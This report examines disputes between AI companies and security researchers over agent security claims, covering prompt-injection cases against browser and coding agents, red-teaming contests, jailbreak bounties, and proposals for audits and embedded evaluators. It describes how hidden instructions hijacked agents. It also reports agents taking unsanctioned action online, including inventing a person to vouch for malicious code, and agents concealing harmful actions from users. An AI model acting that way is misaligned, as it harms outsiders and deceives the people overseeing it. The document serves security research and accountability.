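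The 12-hour figure may not cover all of Cathedral's attempts. Anthropic says Cathedral first spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. Both accounts can be true if Cathedral started counting when it turned to the outside software. The failed attempts are some evidence in Anthropic's favour, although an intruder could still get in through other software.

Anthropic also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. The statement leaves unclear how much of the activity the monitoring missed. Anthropic found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws. It switched off the affected software until the suppliers confirmed a fix, and notified federal officials.

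Cathedral answered only part of the charge about its conduct. A researcher can look at very little data and still fail to report everything they did. The company needs full disclosure to know which systems to check and which passwords to change. Anthropic also had a reason to shift attention to the researchers' behaviour. Someone independent would have to compare the programme's rules with both companies' logs to settle the dispute.

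Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report at The Washington Post's request and concluded that the researchers had found a significant problem. According to 凤凰网's summary of his assessment, connections to outside software are difficult for every company, but Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

The case is relevant to how well Anthropic protects its customers' contact and account details, which no system card measures. It provides no evidence about whether Claude resists prompt injection.

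### What each side stands to gain

Security firms profit from alarm. SquareX uses its page on Comet to urge readers to "Secure Your AI Browser with SquareX Today", and PromptArmor ends its post on Antigravity with an advertisement for its monitoring service. Cathedral sells to the government and companies that its report was meant to alarm. These interests are a reason to check how well a firm's demonstration supports its claims about the danger of a flaw, though they don't make the demonstration false.

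Companies have the opposite incentive, and they decide which flaws are in scope, how severe they are, whether they earn a bounty and often when the researcher may publish. A narrow scope reduces bounty payments and keeps findings out of the count of confirmed flaws. Anthropic closed Rehberger's later report on auto mode without treating it as a vulnerability. But companies also have legitimate reasons for limits. When several people report similar flaws within days of a launch, as happened with Antigravity, paying all of them would reward duplication.

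In these disputes, a company's actions are often better evidence than its statements. Perplexity disabled an interface while calling the report about it false, and Google filed a bug for a flaw it had first called intended behaviour. Inaction is weaker evidence, since a company may leave a real flaw unfixed to avoid the expense.

Researchers have an incentive to publish while a product is in the news, because it brings more attention, but doing so may expose users before a fix is ready. Project Zero, Google's bug-hunting team, normally gives other companies 90 days to fix a flaw. Brave waited 26 days, SquareX 15 and Mindgard six. Waiting longer doesn't guarantee a fix, as Måløy found after giving Microsoft 144 days.

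### Legal protection for researchers

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. In May 2022 the Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to bring charges under the act for good-faith security research. That policy does not stop a company from suing a researcher or closing their account.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that these risks discourage useful work on AI. Companies' terms of service forbid much of what a tester must do, such as trying to get a model to produce harmful text, and the automated systems that catch abusers also catch researchers. Longpre and colleagues proposed two voluntary commitments. In a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its disclosure rules. In a technical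 safe harbour, it protects such researchers from losing their accounts. A company could keep criminals from claiming the same protection by letting universities or other trusted bodies vouch for researchers, or by offering a fair appeal after a suspension.

The second commitment matters more for AI than for most software. Someone looking for bugs in a downloaded program can keep working even if its maker objects, but a researcher who loses access to a hosted model cannot finish the tests or check whether a fix worked.

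The Cathedral case illustrates two limits of this approach. A safe harbour usually protects only researchers who follow the rules the company wrote, and a researcher could lose that protection if the same company accuses them of breaking those rules. A company also can't authorise attacks on someone else's property, so Anthropic could permit tests of its own systems, but only the supplier could permit attacks on the supplier's software.

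### Sharing reports between companies

A second paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025), recommended standard report forms, disclosure programmes that cover safety failures as well as security holes, and a shared system for sending reports to every developer whose product might have the same flaw.

Antigravity is a good argument for a shared reporting system. Rehberger had reported flaws to Windsurf six months before Google released Antigravity with the same weaknesses. A shared system would not have forced Google to fix them, but it could have given Google's security team the reports before launch. Pillar's research also found a single flaw that affected Cursor, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. A researcher who finds such a flaw now has to contact three companies, which may disagree about whether it counts as a vulnerability.

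Sharing details of an unfixed flaw with more companies makes a leak more likely, and one company may fix its product and reveal the flaw while others are still working on it. A coordinator would have to decide who needs to know and set a common publication date.

AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, has an entry for Mindgard's Antigravity finding that identifies the product, the report date and the researcher, and links to Google's own record. The entry describes the flaw as creating a lasting back door, but its impact field is blank. It appeared after Mindgard had published the finding, so it was useful as a record but not as an early warning.

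AI companies have adopted some of these ideas. Anthropic authorises outside tests of its systems through its disclosure programme, and extends the approach to safeguards against misuse through its jailbreak programme and draft CJS scale. Google pays for reports of some attacks on Antigravity's stricter setting.

The gaps are mostly in scope, as the AI Now Institute found with its "Friendly Fire" attack. Each company still judges reports about its own products. Some labs now give selected evaluators inside access, but that does not help an uninvited researcher who finds a flaw if the company closes the report.

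## What the cases share, and how typical they are

The disputes have less in common than they first appear to.

| Case | Claim | Evidence offered | Challenge | Company's reply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | Layered safeguards, though some attacks will succeed | "Thousands of hours" of red teaming, an older product's system card | Hidden text, clipboard trick, unreliable watch mode | Called the problem unsolved | Some fixes, optional Lockdown Mode, browser closed |
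| Claude for Chrome | Attack rates close to zero | Published rates from changing tests | Stronger attackers, forged clicks | Harder tests, new safeguards | 0% for Opus 5 on attacks built for an older model |
| Claude Cowork | Claude reaches only what the user allows | Description of a virtual machine | Files left through an approved address | First stressed user vigilance, later admitted a missed risk | Network rule repaired |
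| Auto mode | Matches or beats manual review | 1,053 paid testers, 0 of 720 injections | Attack that worked in 60% to 80% of runs | Convenience, not a guarantee | Became the default in more apps |
| Fable 5 | No universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours | Bug bounty, outside testers | AISI's progress within days, Amazon's report | Called the jailbreaks minor | 19-day suspension, new classifier |
| Comet | Reported flaw is "entirely false" | None published | Interface could run commands on the computer | "Fake security research" | Interface disabled |
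| Antigravity | Risks already known | Public list of issues | Attack that survived reinstallation | "Intended behavior", then reopened | Bug filed, no reward |
| Cathedral | Model weights and conversations stayed safe | Anthropic's own investigation | Entry through suppliers' software | Researchers broke rules and overstated the risk | Access closed, conduct still disputed |

### Five gaps between claim and evidence

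One complaint about security claims is that the company tested something other than what it sold. OpenAI launched Atlas with a system card for ChatGPT agent, and the 1,000 hours of attacks cited for Fable 5 were on an older model with similar safeguards. Such a mismatch can also make a product look worse than it is, as OpenAI's figures probably did by leaving out the filters around its model. The complaint mostly doesn't apply to auto mode, since Trajectory Labs tested the public version of Claude Code.

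One weakness of the best published figures is that they come from tests with fixed attacks. Anthropic reported a 0% attack success rate for Opus 5 in the browser and no successes in 720 attempts against auto mode, but in both tests the attacks had been refined against an older model, Opus 4.7. A real attacker can refine an attack against the product itself, as Rehberger did with auto mode. OpenAI built an adaptive attacker for Atlas but published no success rates from it. This weakness is not relevant to Cowork, Comet and Antigravity, where the disputes were not about attack rates.

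Auto mode is the only case that used the average user as its baseline, so that gap is not a pattern. Anthropic's severity scale for jailbreaks also depends on a chosen baseline, but it uses other AI models for comparison.

The caveats about auto mode, Fable 5 and Opus 5 were harder to find than the claims. Journalists can widen this gap. The Decoder reported the 0% figure for Opus 5 under a headline suggesting that browser-based prompt injection may be solved, then explained in the article that the figure holds only with auto mode on. The Claude for Chrome pilot is a clear exception, because Anthropic put an unflattering 11.2% in the announcement. OpenAI placed its warning about Atlas near the end of the launch post, but its security chief repeated it publicly the next day.

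Auto mode is the only clear example of a company presenting a feature as protection and later calling it a best effort. Cowork comes close, since Anthropic first responded to the leak by stressing the user's duty to watch Claude, but Anthropic then fixed the rule. OpenAI, by contrast, stated Lockdown Mode's limits at the start.

The Comet dispute and the Cathedral intrusion fit none of the five complaints. Perplexity and SquareX disagreed about whether Comet had a flaw, and Cathedral broke into a company's internal systems, not its product. Better attack statistics would not have prevented the Cowork leak, which came from a wrong assumption about an approved address, or the forged click in Claude for Chrome, which was an ordinary software bug.

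Most of the disputes share an argument about whether a working attack counted as a security flaw. Anthropic classed Rehberger's first report as a matter of model safety, his later one as informative and the Fable 5 jailbreaks as minor. Google said it already knew about Mindgard's finding. In each case the company had a reason to leave the attack out of its count. A customer who hears that a product has no known vulnerabilities can't tell how many findings the company excluded this way.

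### What most agent makers publish

OpenAI and Anthropic dominate the table partly because they publish enough for outside experts to contest. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what the makers of 30 prominent agents had made public by 31 December 2025. It covers agents that could act with little supervision and that had many users or an important developer. Twelve were chat assistants with tools, five were browser agents and 13 were platforms on which businesses build their own agents.

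The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23. Only four agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Comet had no published safety evaluation or outside testing, although it was among the agents that acted with the least supervision.

Makers of business platforms disclosed the least. The index has eight safety fields for each agent, and 66% of them were blank for business platforms, compared with 44% for chat assistants. Business platform makers tend to define safety as data protection and compliance with standards for handling customer information. Certification to those standards is useful to a buyer, but it doesn't show whether a hostile email can hijack the agent.

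A blank entry means that the researchers found no public record, so the company may have run tests it never published. Staufer and colleagues gave developers four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 made substantive comments. The snapshot also predates most of the figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026. Eighteen of the 30 agents had a bug bounty or another programme for reporting flaws, so outsiders often had somewhere to send a finding even when the company had published nothing for them to check.

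The companies in the table are therefore unusual, mostly in ways that reflect well on them. Anthropic described its test, so critics could show that its 0% figure came from attacks on an older model. Most agents have no figure to criticise. Buyers who avoided products because of public disputes would tend to choose ones that nobody outside the company has examined.

### Defences against attackers who adapt

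Academic researchers have also relied heavily on fixed attacks. The 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke in October 2025 came mostly from published research, and the team chose them to cover the main approaches. Three defences gave the model extra instructions, three trained it on examples of attacks, four added a filter for suspicious text, and two used a secret test that a hijacked model should fail.

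The researchers used three automated methods and a contest with more than 500 human participants. Each automated method tries an attack, scores the result and uses the score to improve the next attempt. For each defence, the researchers picked the method they expected to work best.

Training on known attacks gave little protection against new ones. One model trained this way let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks, but the adaptive attack succeeded against it 96% of the time. Three of the four filters each missed more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth missed 71%. Against one of the defences with a secret test, attacks succeeded 95% of the time when the attacker knew the design and 76% when the attacker knew nothing about how it worked, so keeping the design secret would have helped only a little.

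The human contestants together succeeded in every scenario in a selected group, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them. A company that relies only on an automated attacker may therefore miss attacks that a person would find. However, OpenAI's later GPT‑Red beat human red teamers by a wide margin, so people may not keep this advantage.

The conditions favoured the attacker because the automated search had access to a filter's confidence score for each verdict, which an outsider attacking a commercial product usually can't get. Nasr and colleagues still thought filters were worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

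### Public competitions

Competitions come closer to real conditions because many people with different ideas attack the same systems. The largest of 2025 offered $171,800 in prizes and ran from 8 March to 6 April on Gray Swan's platform, with sponsorship from AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants attempted about 1.8 million attacks on 22 models. The models worked as agents with simulated tools in 44 scenarios, and participants didn't know which model they were attacking.

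More than 62,000 attempts in the contest succeeded, and every model failed at least once on every kind of forbidden behaviour. Attacks hidden in outside material succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks the user typed directly. The organisers then ran 4,700 of the successful attacks against 19 models, including some not in the contest. One attack per scenario made the models break their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and ten attacks per scenario made most models do so in nearly all scenarios. More capable models were not reliably more secure.

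A follow-up contest dealt only with hidden instructions and also required that the attack leave no trace in the agent's final answer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts by 464 participants. Attacks succeeded at least once against all 13 models, at rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

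These rates would be higher if the test counted every harmful action, not only the hidden ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attack attempts and also hid it in roughly half of those, which gives the 8.5%. The same arithmetic suggests that Opus 4.5 took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts, four times its headline rate.

Other features of the contest raise the rates. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack, and they knew exactly which action they needed the agent to take. A real attacker would have to guess much of this. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks, and they warn against reading them as the frequency of real-world attacks.

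Participants succeeded at a roughly steady rate throughout the contest. If each model had only a few weaknesses, success should have become harder over time. But a few people may have reused one good idea many times. Four participants each contributed a family of nearly identical attacks, and one family worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5, the strongest model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against the other models, while none of the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen model worked on Opus 4.5. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a summary by the US government's testing centre, CAISI, concludes that comparative tests can help users choose between models. The finding also means that a company with a weak model is at greater risk, because an attacker can develop an attack on another company's product and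 then use it against the weak model.

About 3.4% of all attempts succeeded in the first contest and 3.2% in the second, but the similarity is probably a coincidence rather than a sign of a year without progress. The first contest included attacks typed by the user, the second required concealment, and the models and scenarios had changed.

Gray Swan has run further rounds of the series, up to August 2026. These dates come from the Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which introduced Beam, a model whose weights anyone can download. In November 2026, Reflection was co-sponsoring a three-week public bug bounty for attacks on production agents. Testing finished products, with their filters and permission checks, would answer a common objection to the earlier rounds.

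Reflection's own tests of Beam show how much an attack's success depends on the kind of attacker. With one fixed attack message, hidden instructions succeeded in 3.1% of 949 trials on one benchmark and 3.6% of 560 on another. After Reflection added a short instruction telling the agent to treat outside material as data, the rates fell to 0.3% and zero. Gray Swan then attacked Beam with an automated system that could make up to 200 attempts per scenario. Few individual attempts worked, but the system eventually succeeded in most scenarios.

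The two tests used different scenarios, and only the fixed-attack results include a figure for the added instruction, so this is not a controlled comparison. Reflection at least warned that its result of zero applied only to those trials.

### Evidence that agents are getting harder to hijack

However, several attack success rates have fallen in tests where the attacks stayed the same. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) highlighted a drop on Gray Swan's benchmark from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5 when attackers had 15 attempts. He wrote that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but that "we are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases".

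Google's models improved as well. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their selected attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Part of that drop may be because nobody had written attacks for Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the contest.

Better safeguards helped older models too. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that its new browser safeguards cut the success rate of its own attacker from 13.8% to 2.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 12.0% to 2.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The same safeguards gave Opus 4.5 little added protection against harder attacks.

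How much progress OpenAI appears to have made depends on who measured it. The company trained GPT‑5.6 on attacks from GPT‑Red and reported large gains on its own tests. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the most capable version, Sol, was barely better than GPT‑5.5, with an attack success rate of 20.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 20.8%. The two sets of results also rank the security of the three GPT‑5.6 models in opposite orders. In OpenAI's tests of indirect attacks, which TechRepublic summarised, Luna had the lowest average attack success rate at 2.94%, followed by Terra at 3.32% and Sol at 3.77%. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Luna had the highest rate at 43.9%, followed by Terra at 30.4% and then Sol.

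Jailbreaks also succeed more often when attackers persist. According to VentureBeat, the testing company Promptfoo found that jailbreaks of OpenAI's GPT‑5.2 succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline and 78.5% when the attacker continued over several turns.

The most striking evidence of progress is Fernando Irarrázaval's public challenge, in which 6,000 emails failed to extract a secret from an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6. If the emails had succeeded at the same rate as the attacks on Opus 4.5 in the contest, about 30 would have worked. Either the newer model was much better or the attackers' task was much harder than the average one in the contest.

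The task probably explains much of it. In the contest, no attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 24 of the 37 scenarios, with an average of about 320 attempts at each. It is therefore normal for every attack on a strong model to fail in a given scenario, and that is little evidence of how the model would do in others. Willison reported that Irarrázaval had also given the agent explicit rules against revealing credentials or running commands because of anything in an email. A working assistant can't have rules that simple, because it has to act on some of the emails it receives.

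Still, attackers broke every model in every scenario of the spring 2025 contest. By late 2025, the best model held out in most scenarios, under a stricter definition of success. The rules differed too much to measure the change, but together with the fall in successful attacks on unchanged tests, these results are good evidence that the strongest models are now considerably harder to hijack. There is much less evidence about the average agent on the market.

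### The attacks nobody hears about

Researchers seldom publish their failed attempts to break an agent. If 300 people attack a new product and only the three who succeed publish, readers see the same three reports they would see if only three people had tried. The number of published attacks depends on how many people tried as well as on how weak the product is, so a popular browser can have more of them than an obscure one with worse security.

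This hardly matters for a structural guarantee such as Cowork's network rule, because one leak is enough to refute it. It matters more for a claim about rates, because a published attack is almost no evidence about one unless the researcher reports how many approaches they tried first. Rehberger's 60% to 80% is the success rate of a finished attack and leaves out the attempts he discarded, so it doesn't measure the same thing as Anthropic's 0 of 720.

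Competitions correct much of the bias because the organisers record failures. Dziemian and colleagues' data includes more than 260,000 failed attempts, which independent bloggers would not have published. But participants could choose which models and scenarios to attack, and a few skilled people had a large influence on the results.

Selective disclosure also favours companies. Labs decide which of their tests to publish, and few have a commercial reason to publish bad results. Flaws that a company fixes quietly, or that a researcher sells or keeps for later use, stay out of the public record, and criminals don't publish methods that still work. So the public record overstates how often attacks succeed when researchers try them, and it may understate how many working attacks exist.

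The disputes in the table are a selected group, because claims that survive testing or are never tested rarely make news. These disputes are useful for learning how claims fail, but they can't show what share of claims fail.

### Normalization of deviance

In a December 2025 essay on his blog, Rehberger offered an explanation for why companies and customers keep giving agents more access despite their known weaknesses. He borrowed the term "normalization of deviance" from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers analysed the damage and judged it tolerable, and each safe return made it seem more normal. Then NASA launched on an unusually cold morning, the seals failed and seven astronauts died. Vaughan found that the people involved had mostly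 followed the rules but had gradually changed their idea of what was acceptable.

Rehberger argued that the same thing is happening with AI. Companies know that a model's output is unreliable and that an attacker can influence it, but they build products that rely on it. Every month without a disaster makes this look more reasonable, and people begin to mistake the absence of a successful attack for security.

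Some of the cases fit this account well. OpenAI presented Atlas's inability to download files as a safeguard and later offered downloads as an improvement. Anthropic advised people in March 2026 to run auto mode in isolated environments, but left that advice out of its post when it made auto mode the default in August. In Claude for Chrome, a classifier took over much of the approval work from users.

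Anthropic would reply that it relaxed these limits because of evidence, such as its experiment with paid testers, not because nothing had gone wrong. That is a fair answer for ordinary mistakes, but Anthropic's comparison with human reviewers didn't include a determined attacker. NASA's engineers also had data, though none from a launch that cold.

Other changes strengthened security. OpenAI added Lockdown Mode, and Anthropic repaired Cowork's network rule and stopped its web-reading tool from following links. Standards therefore don't only drift downwards, although all three changes followed public or private reports of specific weaknesses.

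The theory also predicts that the drift will end in serious harm. Willison forecast a "challenger disaster" for coding agents in 2026, but by his own account it had not yet happened as of August.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 100 catalogued vulnerabilities in the personal agent OpenClaw since its release in November 2025, five of them critical. It also notes that in February 2026 the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious "skills", add-ons that people install to give the agent new abilities. Real attackers made these add-ons, but the figures measure how exposed users were, not how many lost money or data.

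The coding agent Cline was actually compromised. In February 2026 the researcher Adnan Khan showed that text in a bug report could hijack the AI system that sorted Cline's bug reports, and that an attacker could then steal the credentials used to publish the software. Days later, someone with stolen credentials published a version of Cline that installed OpenClaw on users' computers without asking. The damage was limited because OpenClaw is not malware, but the attacker could have installed malware instead.

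In July 2026, agents did attack outsiders, though nobody had hijacked them. AISI was testing models' hacking abilities with the developers' classifiers switched off, and had given the agents access to the open internet. In 19 of the cases it found across 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action online, some of it against real people and organisations. One tried to slip malicious code into a stranger's open-source project and invented a second person to vouch for the code. AISI said it knew of no real-world harm. Willison was surprised that the institute had not restricted the agents' network access. If experts whose job is to break these systems can become comfortable with unrestricted access, Rehberger's account is at least plausible.

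Agents may have avoided a major security incident because their defences are good enough, because criminals still have easier ways to steal, or because victims haven't noticed the attacks. The last explanation is hard to dismiss because participants in Dziemian and colleagues' contest carried out thousands of successful attacks that the agent's final answer, the only part many users read, did not reveal. Rehberger's theory also predicts a long period without a major incident before the failure, so the lack of one fits both that theory and the view that agents are already safe enough.

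## What evidence and access would make a claim trustworthy

In the spring of 2026, buyers had little basis for comparing the leading AI companies on prompt injection. VentureBeat compared four companies' published results and found that no two matched. In June, the Frontier Model Forum conceded that many agent security problems have no standard benchmarks or adversarial testing methods.

Some proposals would change what companies report, and others would change who gets to check it.

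### What a claim should state

VentureBeat advises buyers to ask each vendor for a separate attack success rate for every type of agent they plan to use, with and without safeguards, and for a description of how the attacker worked. Buyers should treat any type without a rate as untested. They should also ask the vendor to confirm in writing which figure applies to their setup, because one model can have many. With safeguards and extended thinking on, 2.09% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 in coding, compared with 0.5% in the browser. Without safeguards, the coding figure was 7.03%.

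The vendor should also name the threat it tested. Besides prompt injection, the Frontier Model Forum describes memory poisoning, in which an attacker gradually corrupts what an agent remembers between tasks, and attacks through compromised tools. A low success rate for hidden instructions in email is not evidence that an agent resists either of these other attacks.

Engineers at the software company Red Hat want to standardise the document in which companies report all this. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) argue that differences in structure and format confuse people trying to compare products. They want developers to fill in the same minimum set of fields, increasingly in a form that software can read. Their system card would also include a running record of fixed flaws, with a new type of identifier for safety hazards alongside the CVE numbers for ordinary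 vulnerabilities.

Their earlier proposal for model cards, which this one builds on, has a scope field where a developer excludes known issues it can't or doesn't intend to resolve. Google could have used such a field to tell researchers its position on Antigravity before launch. But a company could also use it to exclude any flaw that is expensive to fix. A buyer who looked only at the record of fixed flaws would not see the excluded ones.

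To see what better reporting would involve, suppose a company advertises an email agent called Larkspur as "highly resistant to attack". No test result could prove that wrong. The company could instead publish a statement like this one, in which all the details are invented:

> We tested Larkspur 4.2 at its default settings in November 2026 against instructions hidden in incoming email. An attack succeeded if the agent sent private data to an outsider or deleted mail, which we checked by inspecting the mailbox. Five outside red-teamers made 50 attempts in each of 120 scenarios that we had kept out of training. They knew how our filters work and could revise an attack after each failure. At least one attack succeeded in 9 of the 120 scenarios (7.5%, 95% confidence interval about 4% to 14%), and 48 of the 6,000 attempts succeeded (0.8%). With the filters off, attacks succeeded in 31 scenarios.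 The filters wrongly blocked 0.6% of ordinary actions. Six of the nine failures involved calendar invitations, and we have not fixed that weakness. We did not test attachments, memory poisoning or compromised tools. These results no longer apply once we change the model or the filters.

A critic can now check the claim by buying version 4.2, writing new scenarios and giving equally well-informed attackers 50 tries at each. If the attackers succeed in half of the scenarios, the company needs to explain why its own results were different. Users learn to keep Larkspur away from calendar invitations, and a buyer can see that 0.8% and 7.5% come from the same test.

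The confidence interval accounts only for chance in which 120 scenarios the company used, and it assumes they were a fair sample. If real attackers are more skilled than the five red-teamers, the true rate could be well above 14%.

Such a test takes weeks of skilled work, and the result is much less attractive in an advertisement than "highly resistant". The test would also miss attacks that nobody thought to try. Rehberger's attack on auto mode contained no malicious instruction of the kind being tested, and the forged click in Claude for Chrome was an ordinary software bug. The company could also run the test three times and publish only the best result, and readers would have no way of knowing.

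### Commissioned and government tests

One remedy is to have someone else run the test. Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to attack auto mode using scenarios that Trajectory Labs wrote and did not share, so Anthropic couldn't have trained its models on them. Commissioned tests are quick to arrange and can cover a finished product, but the company decides which product to test and usually has a say in what the public learns. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) says that developers typically give outsiders access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can then influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. OpenAI has published some of the confidentiality and publication terms it uses with outside testers, which at least lets readers judge how free the testers were.

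Government testers don't depend on the company for money, but they need its cooperation. The UK's AI Security Institute found this when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it first. The public may also have to rely on the company's summary of the results, as with the US tests of Fable 5's safeguards.

Brundage and colleagues don't want to rely on governments alone, because governments may lack the expertise, staff and speed to keep up with AI companies. They also want auditors to be free from both political and commercial influence, and public funding protects only against commercial influence.

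### Audits and levels of assurance

Under one proposal, private auditors, some of them nonprofits, would check companies' safety and security claims using confidential information, as financial auditors already do. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. An agent that leaks a user's files would fall under information security, which includes theft of user data.

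Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels that describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly judge a single system. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1, which corresponds to the best current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI. Their near-term goal for the most advanced developers is level 2, where auditors see more non-public information and assess the company as a whole. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

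With more access, an outside expert might have found that one of Claude Cowork's approved addresses accepted other customers' credentials. A tester with only the product could have tried thousands of hidden instructions without noticing this weakness, but an auditor who could read Anthropic's closed vulnerability reports would have found Rehberger's description of it.

The hardest problem is payment, because auditors have a reason to be lenient if the companies they audit pick and pay them. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms, so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor. People who move between the industry and auditing would face a waiting period. They also want a body modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.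 They call for other ways of paying auditors but present this as work still to do.

Staff at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write the paper. These nonprofits and companies evaluate AI and would gain from more demand for audits. That is a reason to take the part of the proposal about supervising auditors seriously, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

### METR's staff inside Anthropic

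In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun this work. Anthropic wrote that evaluators need expertise and independence and should not hold equity in the company.

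Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but cannot veto publication.

METR's first reports under high access, published on 5 November, were about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They don't cover prompt injection, but they are the best available test of what this kind of access can achieve. In its public risk report that August, Anthropic put the speedup at less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two but it considered a higher figure plausible.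 METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outsider reading only the public report could not have known that its wording was firmer than the private version's.

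The public had to take much of METR's reasoning on trust, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they can't check whether it supports the conclusions.

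In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside. He adds that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

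Gyges wrote before the November reports, in which METR publicly questioned a claim by the company giving it access. This is some evidence that the social ties don't keep METR quiet. It doesn't answer the point about authority, because the disagreement was fairly mild and nobody knows what Anthropic would do after a damaging report.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise in September, and on 16 November the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms differ a good deal, and the table compares them with the other arrangements.

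| Arrangement | Who chooses the tests | Who pays | What testers may see | Who can hold back findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned test of auto mode | Trajectory Labs wrote the scenarios, Anthropic chose the product | Anthropic | The public product | not given |
| UK government test of Fable 5 | AISI | Taxpayers | The launch version | not given |
| Proposed audit | The auditor | Often the company, until there is an alternative | Model internals, training processes, records, staff | Public version may leave out secrets |
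| METR at Anthropic | not given | not given | Internal tools and private reports | Anthropic can redact but not veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Apollo, within four agreed questions | not given | Selected models, training data, monitoring records, approved staff | OpenAI can redact confidential material |
| METR at OpenAI | METR, within one training run | not given | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts, monitoring records | OpenAI can redact confidential material |
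| Transluce at OpenAI | Agreed review of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No fee, but OpenAI covers computing costs | A few models with their raw reasoning, selected tests | OpenAI can request redactions and bars results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Agreed help with monitoring and debugging training | not given | The models' internal workings | OpenAI can redact confidential material |

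Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most complete account of its terms. Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests of alignment, which check whether models behave as their developers intend. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI will decide whether to grant any more access, but Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted findings.

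Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the measures meant to control them, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

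Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls well short of what Altman promised. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and he thinks its role looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

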